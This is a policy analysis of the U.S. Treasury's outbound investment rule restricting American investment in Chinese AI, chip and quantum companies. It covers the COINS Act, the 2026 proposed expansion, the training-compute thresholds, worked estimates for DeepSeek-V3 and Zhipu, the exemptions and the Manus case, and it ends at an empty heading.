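# The debate over the U.S. Treasury's outbound AI investment rule: does it work, and how far should it reach?

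## What does the rule restrict, and why did Congress write it into law?

Since 2 January 2025 the U.S. Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence, computer chips and quantum technology. It bans some of these investments and requires Americans to report others. The programme is called the Outbound Investment Security Program, and its regulations (31 CFR Part 850) are commonly known as the outbound rule. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. In October 2026 Treasury proposed a much broader replacement. Lawmakers, investors and analysts disagree about how far the restrictions should reach and whether they hold back Chinese AI at all.

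The rule was meant to close a gap left by export controls, the Commerce Department rules on which goods and technology may be sold abroad. Those controls could stop an American firm from selling certain equipment to a Chinese chip company, but they did not generally stop an American venture fund from buying a tenth of that company, taking a board seat and introducing the founders to engineers and later investors. Congress nearly addressed this in 2018, when it strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Early versions of that law also covered American investment abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), lawmakers and officials diluted or dropped those provisions, partly under pressure from business, and Congress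 tightened export controls instead.

In *Executive Order 14105* of 9 August 2023, President Biden (2023) declared a national emergency over China's progress in technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses, and told Treasury to write rules on American investment in them. His reasoning was based on the "intangible benefits" that investors bring besides money, which the order lists as greater standing and prominence, help with management, contacts with investors and skilled people, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. A start-up can replace money more easily than it can replace a well-known backer who recruits its executives and whose name reassures the next investor. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a broader argument to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down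 on high-tech investments*, that capital can speed up militarily useful work just as a transfer of technology can.

Biden's order asserted this mechanism without estimating how much American investors have helped any Chinese developer. The idea still shaped the rule. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the final text of the regulations, focuses on deals likely to convey both capital and intangible benefits. Someone who buys a few shares on a stock exchange gives the company no advice or introductions, and the rule does not restrict such purchases.

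### How an investor applies the rule

The rule binds every "U.S. person", which means any American citizen or permanent resident, any company or fund organised under American law (including its foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. Biden also allowed Treasury to cover foreign companies that a U.S. person controls, and to stop Americans at foreign funds from knowingly directing deals they could not lawfully make themselves.

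The other party to the deal is a "covered foreign person", meaning a person or company from a country of concern that does one of the listed kinds of work. The only country of concern in the 2025 rule is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it is organised under Chinese law, has its principal place of business in China, or is at least half owned by Chinese persons. The text Treasury released for comment in June 2024 also covered some firms that hold stakes in such companies. A firm with a stake in a Chinese chip developer, for example, would count if that developer accounted for more than half of the firm's business on any of several financial measures.

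Five kinds of deal fall under the rule:

- buying equity, or rights that can turn into equity
- lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a right to convert the debt into shares
- forming a joint venture
- setting up or buying operations in China (a "greenfield" investment)
- putting money as a limited partner, that is, a passive backer, into a non-American fund that the investor knows will probably invest in a Chinese company

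Treasury exempted several categories of deal besides listed shares.

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy a tenth of a chip start-up in Shenzhen. The rule covers the deal because the fund is a U.S. person, the start-up is a covered foreign person, and the purchase is an equity deal. Whether the fund may invest depends on the start-up's technology. Biden told Treasury to prohibit investments in technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat and to require notification for those that may only contribute to one. For chips, Treasury's June 2024 draft prohibited investments in design software, certain manufacturing and packaging tools, advanced chips and supercomputers. It required notification for investments in the design, manufacture and packaging of all other chips. The fund may therefore buy its stake if the start-up designs ordinary chips, though it must file a notification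 within 30 days after closing, but it may not invest if the start-up designs advanced ones. Nearly all covered quantum deals are prohibited, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). For AI, whether a deal is prohibited or requires notification depends on what the system is for and how much computation went into training it.

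Treasury does not approve the fund's decision. This is the main practical difference from CFIUS, where officials examine individual transactions and can block them or attach conditions. Under the outbound rule, the investor classifies the deal and bears the consequences of getting it wrong. An investor cannot always plead ignorance, because Treasury's 2024 draft treated an investor as knowing a fact if it actually knew it, was aware that it was highly probable, or could have found it out through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". In practice, investors have to question the target company, ask for contractual assurances and keep a record of both.

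Self-assessment costs the government little and is quick for investors who are sure whether the rule covers their deal, but it gives Treasury only a partial view of the market. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the new proposal, reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. That figure leaves out the deals that investors abandoned and those they wrongly judged to be outside the rule, so a low count could reflect either successful deterrence or poor compliance.

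### Four designs for a law

While Treasury was writing its regulations, members of Congress were proposing legislation. The Congressional Research Service highlights four bills from 2023, each of which would have worked differently.

S. 2678, from Senators Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, would only have required notification. The best argument for it is that a government with no record of these deals cannot tell which of them do harm, so it should collect that record before banning anything. Analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group wrote in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) that they had expected Treasury to start biotechnology in the notifiable tier so that it could first learn about the risks. The drawback of a notification law is that it lets every deal go ahead, including the ones that later look like mistakes.

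Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to prohibit investment in key sectors (H.R. 6349). Sector bans cover even companies that officials have never heard of. Congress eventually endorsed this reasoning in the COINS Act, whose preamble refers to "countless known and unknown entities" developing technologies with both civilian and military uses. Investors can also read a sector rule before signing anything. But the sector has to be defined carefully, because developers can work around a definition that is too narrow, and one that is too broad deprives harmless businesses of investors.

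A third bill, H.R. 3136 from Representative Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, would have set up case-by-case review, which some called a "reverse CFIUS". The argument for it is that two investments in the same sector can carry very different risks, and an official who sees the contract before closing can stop one and allow the other, which no general rule can do. But it would also create a new bureaucracy with discretion over private deals and delay investors whose deals are harmless. Businesses had resisted outbound controls in 2018, and a review board was the most intrusive of the four options.

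Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, proposed sanctions on named Chinese companies instead of sector-wide rules (H.R. 760). Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, also preferred sanctions. With a list, investors can look up a company and be nearly certain whether it is covered. The government can also forbid them to hold a listed company's publicly traded shares, which the outbound rule does not do. But officials must first find and document each target, and a young AI company may have taken American money and advice long before they list it.

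According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), some opponents wanted no new regime, arguing that existing sanctions and export controls could deal with the risks. This is a serious objection where a Chinese developer depends on American equipment, because the government can withhold the equipment directly. It is weaker where an American investor provides advice or a reputation, which can't be stopped at the border. Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024), a law firm's guide, quotes Treasury's position that the rule is there to "complement" export controls and inbound reviews. Several business groups accepted Treasury's targeted approach but feared that foreign competitors would take whatever business American firms gave up in China.

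The COINS Act combines three of the four designs: notification, sector bans, and a separate power to sanction companies. Congress dropped the fourth, case-by-case review. The nearest thing to it is a process Treasury must now set up for investors to ask in confidence whether a planned deal would be prohibited, though the answer does not bind Treasury.

### Why it failed in 2024 and passed in 2025

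Congress nearly passed an earlier version in December 2024. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer both backed it, while Wall Street was wary, as Semafor reported in *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill*. The measure was first meant for the annual defence bill, but Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, kept it out. Semafor's *Restrictions on US investment in China may find spot* (2024) attributes his decision to his opposition to the defence bill's limits on transgender health care. This baffled the China measure's supporters, since he had no evident objection to it.

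Johnson then moved it to a stopgap spending bill. The bill's text, released on the night of 17 December, included the outbound provisions, as Axios reported in *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024). Elon Musk, then an adviser to President-elect Donald Trump, attacked the bill in dozens of posts, and Trump opposed it too. A few days later, Congress passed a spending bill without the investment curbs. The bill had been cut from more than 1,500 pages to about 100, according to Ma (2024) in *The spending bill that averted a shutdown shrank*.

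DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, suggested in *DeLauro in Letter to Congressional Leadership* (2024) that Musk may have upended the process to remove the China provision and protect his own investments in China. Her letter establishes that his business interests there gave him a stake in the outcome, but not that he acted on it. In the posts quoted in Axios' *Tech measures in limbo after CR collapse* (2024), he condemned the spending bill as a whole, and his campaign threatened every other policy rider in the very long bill too. It is safer to conclude that the measure failed because both of the bills carrying it ran into fights over other things.

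In 2025 its supporters went back to the defence bill. Cornyn and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, led the Senate effort with the FIGHT China Act, which the Senate passed as part of its defence bill that October. Barr, who had earlier written the sanctions bill, introduced the House version. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Could Hand Beijing A Win As China Investment Crackdown Falters* reported that some House members still doubted in early December that the provisions would survive. The House passed the defence bill with the provisions included by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to PYMNTS's *Defense Spending Law Restricts US Investment in Chinese Tech Companies*. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. Those votes were on the entire defence budget, so they are poor evidence of how many members cared about outbound investment. Better evidence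 is the list of sponsors, which ran from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, to Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat.

Cornyn told the Senate that every American dollar invested in a Chinese company goes toward the potential production of weapons, according to *Ahead of House Passage, Cornyn Praises Long-Awaited Outbound Investment Measures* (2025), a release from his office. The law Congress passed, the COINS Act, is narrower than his argument implies. It leaves Americans free to invest in most of the Chinese economy and exempts publicly traded shares, even those of companies in the listed sectors.

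### What the statute adds

Treasury's rule had been in effect for almost a year when Congress acted. The usual explanation for writing it into law is permanence. The 2025 rule rested on an executive order, which any president can revoke, and on a national emergency that the president has to renew every year. Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025, but his administration was then also reviewing the order. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), took the new "express statutory authorization" as a sign of the programme's vitality and of concern in both parties.

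The law gives the rule only limited protection from later administrations. Under the act's central section (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521*, 2025), the Treasury secretary "shall" issue regulations requiring notification but only "may" prohibit investments. If a future secretary decides not to ban deals in a listed technology, investors must report them instead. Congress also left it to Treasury to define the technologies. A later administration could therefore turn today's bans into reporting duties, or narrow what counts as an AI system, through a new round of public comment. It could not abolish the reporting system without Congress. The title expires seven years after enactment, in December 2032, unless Congress renews it.

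The law more clearly widened the rule's scope. Biden's order limited Treasury to three sectors and one country. Congress added high-performance computing and hypersonic systems (weapons and vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound), and added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries. After consulting congressional committees and taking public comment, Treasury can now also add new kinds of transaction and further technologies that enable a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

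The act's general provisions, in CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), also authorise up to $150 million a year for the first two fiscal years and let the president hire up to 15 people directly. Treasury gets the money only if Congress later appropriates it. A separate part of the act allows, but does not require, the president to forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of a Chinese company's shares or debt if the company knowingly has significant operations in China's defence or surveillance sectors.

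The reporting requirement may be the most useful addition for judging whether the programme works. Treasury must send Congress a report by June 2027 and annually after that, listing each enforcement action and notification, with the parties and the technology involved. The reports must be unclassified, though they may include a classified annex, and Treasury may withhold confidential details. Until now, outsiders have had little more than the figure of about 100 notifications.

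The act gave Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue its new regulations. Treasury published its proposal, a new Part 851 that would replace Part 850, on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The 2025 rule stays in force until a final rule replaces it. The proposal would replace the computing-power test for AI with a ban on investing in Chinese developers of any AI system. Outside AI, it would prohibit investment across much of biotechnology, from drug compounds and biofuels to brain-computer interfaces. It would also add the hypersonic and supercomputing sectors that Congress listed and extend the chip bans to products such as high-bandwidth memory.

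## Should the rule single out powerful models or cover all AI?

The 2025 rule does not cover most Chinese AI, while the 2026 proposal would bar Americans from investing in any Chinese company that develops AI. The better approach depends partly on how well the current tests of purpose and computing power work, and partly on whether a Chinese company that makes, say, crop-monitoring software threatens the United States at all.

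### The tests in the 2025 rule

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), defines an AI system broadly. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set, and any software, hardware, application or tool that runs on such a system "in whole or in part". Treasury then narrows coverage by the system's intended use and its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

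| What the Chinese company develops | 2025 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the developer intends for such use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
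| AI designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but not exclusively | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (simulated break-ins) or the control of robots | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Any other model trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Any other AI | No restriction | Prohibited |

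The 2025 rule prohibits an otherwise notifiable deal if the company is on any of several government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

The purpose tests depend on a developer's intentions, which an investor can't observe. Commenters told Treasury that they would struggle to distinguish a system "designed" for military use from one "exclusively designed" for it. Treasury replied that investors could look at the developer's funders and customers, how far it has customised the model, how the system performs in tests and what data it was trained on. But it conceded that design intent can be hard to establish at an early-stage start-up. The compute test was partly a remedy for this, because an investor may not need to establish intent once a model exceeds a threshold.

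### Why Treasury counted operations

Compute is a single number, which suits a rule that investors apply themselves. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable than others built at about the same time. A compute threshold also spares most small developers. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, just under the lowest threshold.

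Treasury considered other measures of capability but chose compute to be consistent with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, less than three weeks after the outbound rule took effect.

The reasons for the specific thresholds are less clear. Treasury's 2024 draft offered 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 as options for the ban threshold. Several commenters wanted 10^26, arguing that it was more likely to isolate the systems that pose acute threats, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25. Treasury chose 10^25. For notification, it chose 10^23, the lowest of its three options, after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models that would cover. The thresholds therefore reflect the state of the Chinese industry in 2024 more than any finding about when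 a model becomes dangerous. The lower threshold for biology had even less support. One commenter called the link between training compute and biological risk inconclusive and suggested requiring only notification. Treasury answered in general terms that the models above its thresholds had implications for national security.

### How DeepSeek-V3 scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, just before the rule took effect. A standard way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of active parameters and by the number of training tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. "Active" matters because DeepSeek-V3 routes each token through only a part of itself. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion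 of its 671 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The result is 33 times the notification threshold but only a third of the prohibition threshold. On compute alone, an American could have bought a stake in DeepSeek in 2025 and only had to report it. DeepSeek could have tripled its training data, to about 45 trillion tokens, before the deal became illegal. The estimate is also easy to get wrong, since an investor who used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 operations and conclude that the rule banned the deal.

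Treasury reserved its bans for "particularly acute" threats, and DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest Chinese models of its time. Either the model did not pose such a threat, or the threshold for a ban was too high.

### What the count misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take a quarter of that in two years, and investors would only have to report a deal with its maker. After seven years, it would fall below the notification threshold too.

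Defenders of the test can answer that Treasury can change the thresholds. The rule directs Treasury to review periodically, together with the Commerce Department, whether they still work, and to update them by public notice. Treasury also said it did not expect to apply a new threshold to existing investments. But the original figures were still in place when the law firm Pillsbury compared the rule with the COINS Act, which Congress passed in December 2025.

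It isn't obvious whether Treasury should raise or lower the thresholds over time. If it wants to single out the few most advanced developers, as commenters who asked for 10^26 did, it should raise them as ordinary models grow. Keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach would instead mean lowering them as training becomes more efficient, and each cut would catch more companies whose models are unremarkable. Treasury never clearly chose between these aims.

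The count has also become harder to define. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers would count as using about 4 × 10^22 operations, below every threshold, even if the stronger model had used more than 10^25. Developers also put models through later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The estimate above omits those stages, and the rule gives no method for adding them.

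The rule can also err by covering too much. It says a company "develops" an AI system if it substantively modifies someone else's model. Treasury exempted fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) only when the company uses the result internally and not for commercial, military or surveillance purposes. A start-up that heavily modifies a large open model and sells the product may therefore count as developing a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, although its own work used a tiny fraction of that number.

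An outside investor often can't check any of these numbers, but this objection seems weaker than the others because a developer's intentions are at least as hard to verify. The investor's duty of diligent inquiry also means comparing the company's answers with public information and treating evasive replies as a warning. Because the main thresholds are a hundredfold apart, a rough estimate is usually enough. One commenter in 2024 defended compute as easier to administer than the alternatives, despite its limitations.

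Timing is a bigger problem, because a laboratory raising its first round of money may not have trained a large model yet. There is then little computing power to count, even though an investor's contacts and reputation probably help the laboratory most at that stage. One commenter suggested also covering companies that have the large computing clusters needed to train advanced models. Treasury said it would consider something similar in a later update, once it had worked out how to avoid covering clusters that serve consumer or commercial applications.

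### A ban on investing in any AI developer

In its 2026 proposal, Treasury drops the thresholds for AI instead of fixing them. WilmerHale explains that Americans could not invest in a covered Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", whatever the system's size or purpose. The term is confusing because the proposal uses it to mean AI in general, while researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Wiseman and Tang describe the term as Trump's favoured one, and the law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), links it to an executive order.

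According to Rhodium Group, the new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. The 2025 rule had restricted AI for "the control of robotic systems" without defining the phrase.

Some of this breadth is already in the present definition, which extends to products that run partly on AI. The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024), a trade association of American companies that do business in China, asked Treasury to delete that clause before the rule was final. Treasury kept it but noted that it covers only companies that design or substantively modify the underlying model, not those that merely use it. The clause matters less under the present rule because a company must also meet a purpose or compute test. Under the proposal, the definition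 would be almost the only test of which AI companies Americans may fund.

Congress did not require Treasury to drop the two tiers for AI. Pillsbury's chart shows that the COINS Act lists "artificial intelligence systems" as both a prohibited and a notifiable technology. For chips, the act puts only "advanced" technology in the prohibited category. The act also lets the secretary set technical parameters for each category, as Treasury acknowledges in *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act*. So Treasury could have kept two tiers for AI and redrawn them.

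The proposal would substantially change how the rule treats AI, though its changes to the programme as a whole may be modest. Wiley calls the changes to the list of covered technologies and countries "modest" but counts the AI restrictions among the most significant. American investors can currently invest in a Chinese start-up that trains a small model to schedule hospital appointments, but the proposal would bar them from doing so.

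Rhodium Group's explanation is that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to pick out the advanced models. The DeepSeek-V3 figures and the problems with distillation and later training support this. But it explains only half of what Treasury did, because trouble measuring how advanced a model is doesn't make the hospital scheduler dangerous or justify dropping the purpose tests. To justify that, Treasury would also have to argue that nobody can reliably separate civilian AI from military AI in China.

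### Military AI or all AI?

Some of the best evidence for that claim comes from an analyst who wanted a narrower programme. Ngor Luong (2024), then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, advised the government to "carefully scope" the restrictions to keep American money and intangible benefits away from military AI. Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* addressed Treasury's first outline of the rule, from 2023, which would have banned investment in AI designed "exclusively" for military, intelligence or surveillance use.

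She thought that word would leave out too many systems, because most AI is flexible and customers can adapt it. Her example was 4Paradigm, a Chinese company with civilian and military products, which won a contract in 2020 to supply the Chinese army with decision-making software and tools for soldiers and machines to work together. She and colleagues at CSET, the Center for a New American Security and the Atlantic Council proposed covering AI intended "entirely or in part" for such uses. The final rule partly does this, since it also bans investment where the developer intends a military use for a system it did not design exclusively for one.

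Luong's testimony therefore gives some support to a broad ban, because a test based on purpose will miss many of the companies that matter if a commercial company can sell to the army whenever the army asks. But she proposed looking at the company as well as the technology. She recommended that the government identify problematic developers and users so that investors would not have to guess. Otherwise, she warned, one firm might turn down a deal as prohibited while a less careful competitor went ahead with it.

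Treasury rejected a new list of companies in 2024, arguing that it would change constantly, miss many targets and encourage companies to restructure to escape it. A flat ban treats 4Paradigm and a maker of tutoring software alike. It therefore avoids those problems and the inconsistent judgements that worry Luong, at least for companies that plainly develop AI.

In other cases, the ban would mean that investors no longer had to count computing operations, but they would have to work out whether a carmaker or a factory-equipment company develops AI or only buys it. If the final rule keeps the current meaning of "develop", the answer would depend largely on how heavily the company had modified its supplier's model. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal would require "more substantial compliance programs".

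Commenters also asked Treasury for civilian exemptions in 2024, seeking to protect investment in health care, education and agriculture and to exempt medical and automotive robots from notification. Treasury refused the robot exemptions because they would leave the government knowing less about deals involving technology with both civilian and military uses. That is a good reason to require notification, but it does little to justify a ban. Once every covered AI deal is illegal, lawful investors have none to report, and Treasury loses the information on trends and capital flows that it said notifications would supply.

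Treasury could instead keep the bans on military AI and the largest models, and require notification for every other AI developer. That would give it a record of the small companies it now knows little about and leave the tutoring firm free to raise money. But notification would not stop harmful deals, and Treasury would still need a threshold for the largest models. That threshold would have to be about 3 × 10^24 operations or lower to ban investment in the developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3 on compute alone.

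## What do the exemptions and the limits of enforcement let through?

Even a ban on investing in every Chinese AI developer would leave Americans lawful ways to own part of one. The proposal would keep the main exemptions in the 2025 rule, the biggest of which covers shares traded on a stock exchange. Treasury would also still rely on investors to judge how the rule applies to their own deals, with a small staff to catch those who judge wrongly.

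### What is exempt, and why

Most of the exemptions follow from Treasury's aim of stopping investments that bring help as well as money. The rule lets Americans buy publicly traded shares on any exchange, as long as they get no more than "standard minority shareholder protections", the rights ordinary small shareholders have.

The Treasury Department exempted limited partners' commitments of up to $2 million to a foreign fund, reasoning that a small backer has little influence over what the fund does. A larger backer is exempt if the fund promises by contract not to use that backer's money for deals that the rule would prohibit or require it to report. The $2 million limit applies to each investor, not to the fund, so 50 unconnected Americans could together put $100 million into a fund that buys Chinese AI companies.

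Treasury also exempted some transactions within a corporate group so that companies would not have to cut off existing operations immediately. An American parent can keep financing its Chinese subsidiary's ordinary business and can maintain restricted work that the subsidiary was doing before January 2025. The exemption does not cover restricted work that a subsidiary starts later.

A national-interest waiver depends on a government decision rather than on the form of the deal. The COINS Act largely keeps these waivers and the other exemptions, according to the law firm Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Congress also spelled out exemptions for bank lending and other financial services. The exemption for underwriting, in which a bank organises and guarantees a sale of shares, is new, according to White & Case's *NDAA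 for FY 2026 and the impending changes*.

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists several smaller exemptions, including derivatives, shares that employees receive as pay, and money that investors had committed to a fund before the rule took effect. It also confirms that consulting, licensing and procurement contracts fall outside the rule unless the parties use them to evade it, and that Americans may work for a covered Chinese company. This gap may matter more than the listed exemptions. A well-connected American can recruit executives for a Chinese AI laboratory and introduce it to investors for a fee. The rule applies if that person does the same things after buying a stake in a private round, because Treasury restricts intangible benefits only when they come with an investment.

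The COINS Act also lets Treasury exempt small investments, and Treasury has proposed a limit of $50,000. Press accounts disagree on what this would cover. Wiseman and Tang reported that the whole rule would apply only to investments above that amount. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) reports that the exemption lifts only the duty to notify, that transactions over the previous 12 months count together towards the limit, and that prohibited deals stay illegal at any size. Radar Digital's account is probably right, because it is more specific and fits the programme's purpose better. An investor who puts in only $40,000 can still bring a start-up useful contacts. If so, the exemption would not help investors in AI, where Treasury proposes to prohibit every covered deal. It would mainly help small investors in makers of ordinary chips.

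### One company, before and after its listing

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about HK$4.35 billion ($558 million). The Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List, an export blacklist, a year earlier. According to Zhipu's technical report, its GLM-4.5 model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 23 trillion tokens. The estimate used above for DeepSeek-V3 gives:

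6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 operations

If compute were the only test, an American fund would only have had to report a private investment in Zhipu, but the rule prohibited it because Zhipu was blacklisted. The stock-market exemption overrides both the reporting requirement and the prohibition. Treasury explained the exemption's scope in guidance issued on 23 December 2025, just over two weeks before Zhipu's listing. *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, summarizes the guidance, which applies to an American fund interested in Zhipu as follows.

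| When | What the fund does | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | Buys shares in a private funding round | Prohibited |
| Before the listing | Agrees to buy shares in the offering, and acquires them once they are publicly traded | Exempt |
| Before the listing | Agrees to buy shares in the offering, and acquires them before they are publicly traded | Prohibited |
| After the listing | Buys existing shares on the exchange | Exempt |
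| After the listing | Buys new shares from Zhipu, of the same class as those already trading | Exempt |
| After the listing | Buys shares that come with a special right to appoint a director | Prohibited |

The second row is the most surprising. Treasury looks at whether the shares are publicly traded when the fund acquires them, regardless of when it signed the contract. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte infers that Americans may act as cornerstone investors, who agree before an offering to buy a fixed amount of the shares. In Hong Kong, the prospectus names these investors, partly to reassure other investors. The exemption therefore allows something very close to the "standing and prominence" that Biden's order counted among the dangers of American investment.

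When a fund buys new shares in an offering after the listing, its money goes to the company, which can spend it on chips and engineers. The money goes to the seller if the fund buys existing shares on the exchange. Treasury exempts both purchases because the fund ends up with the same kind of share.

Treasury also changed its position on the right to nominate directors. It had held that a right to nominate a candidate for the board went beyond ordinary shareholder protections. But Chinese law gives that right to anyone with 1% of a company, and Hong Kong law to anyone with 2.5%, so an investor could have lost the exemption by buying enough shares. Under the new guidance, a fund may hold a nomination right that similar shareholders also have, but not a right to appoint a director without a shareholder vote.

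American banks can also work on the offering, as long as they don't acquire a stake in connection with it. So the rule could stop an American venture fund from investing in Zhipu in 2025 without stopping an American bank from helping the company go public, or American funds from buying its shares on the first day of trading.

### Does passive money help a Chinese developer?

Critics of the exemption argue that money helps Chinese companies even without advice. The House Select Committee on China, then led by Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, investigated the asset manager BlackRock and the index provider MSCI. In April 2024, the committee reported that American financial institutions had channelled more than $6.5 billion in a year to 63 Chinese companies that the U.S. government had blacklisted or flagged. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat, proposed legislation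 aimed at Chinese shares in index funds.

Their economic argument is that more buyers push up a company's share price, so it can raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and wants to raise $500 million. It must issue new shares equal to 5% of its existing ones. If losing American buyers cut its value by 5%, to $9.5 billion, it would have to issue about 5.3%. The difference is small, and it would shrink if Chinese or Gulf investors bought the shares that Americans could not.

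The exemption may have a larger effect earlier in a company's life. Venture investors put money into young companies hoping to sell their shares later, often after a listing. If Americans can buy at that point, a Chinese venture fund can expect a better price and has more reason to invest. The exemption may therefore offset part of the investment that private start-ups lose under the rule, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

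The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents banks and brokers, supported an exemption for listed shares. An index fund copies a published list of shares, and its managers do not normally meet or advise the companies. Without the exemption, the fund would have to find out what every Chinese company in its index develops, and pension funds that invest through it would bear the cost. That burden would be much greater under the 2026 proposal, because a carmaker or an appliance company may develop some AI.

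The defenders have the better argument against a general ban, which would create a lot of work for passive investors and have an uncertain, possibly small effect on Chinese companies. Their argument is much weaker for a company like Zhipu, which the government has already identified as a concern. An index fund can remove a named company without investigating anything, and the COINS Act already allows the president to forbid purchases of shares in some Chinese defence and surveillance companies.

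### Manus and the question of what counts as Chinese

Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis. A start-up with teams in Beijing and Wuhan launched it in March 2025. The next month Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million.

By May, Treasury was asking Benchmark about the deal. Semafor reported that the firm's lawyers had approved it partly because Manus was a "wrapper", a product built around other companies' AI models, and did not develop its own. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China that summer. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved. Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark.

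In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. The Chinese government investigated the purchase and in 2026 ordered the companies to unwind it.

The case offers evidence for both sides of the debate. Within months of the rule taking effect, a leading American venture firm backed a promising Chinese start-up with its money and reputation, which is what Biden's order was meant to prevent. But the company left China after taking the money and nearly became American. Beijing's order suggests that Chinese officials saw its departure as a loss. If so, American investment sometimes draws talent out of China, and a ban would give up that benefit.

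Treasury's proposal would make a deal like Benchmark's much harder to defend. The new AI definition covers agent software, which weakens the "wrapper" argument. Two other changes deal with the company's location:

- **Principal place of business.** Treasury would also look at where a company carries on its main business activities, whatever address it gives as its headquarters. A start-up could not escape by opening an office in Singapore while its engineers stayed in Beijing.
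- **Control or direction.** A company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person could direct its management through shares, a contract or any other means.

The second change would go further by covering foreign companies that private Chinese citizens control in practice. The 2025 rule already covers a foreign company that the Chinese government controls, but for private owners it relies mainly on their share of ownership and votes. U.S. Treasury gives the example of a company based outside China with ten directors, six of them Chinese citizens. The company counts as Chinese because Chinese citizens hold 60% of the votes on the board. If it instead had four Chinese directors and a minority of Chinese shareholders, but its Chinese founder made all the important decisions, it would count as Chinese under the proposal but not under the 2025 rule.

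This would cover Manus whether it had really moved to Singapore or only on paper. It could also cover a company in London whose founder holds a Chinese passport but has no other tie to China. Investors would have to work out who really runs a company, which is harder than counting directors. Treasury could narrow the test by requiring some business connection to China as well as a Chinese founder. That would still cover start-ups that move only their headquarters, but not those that leave China altogether.

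### Military companies and American executives

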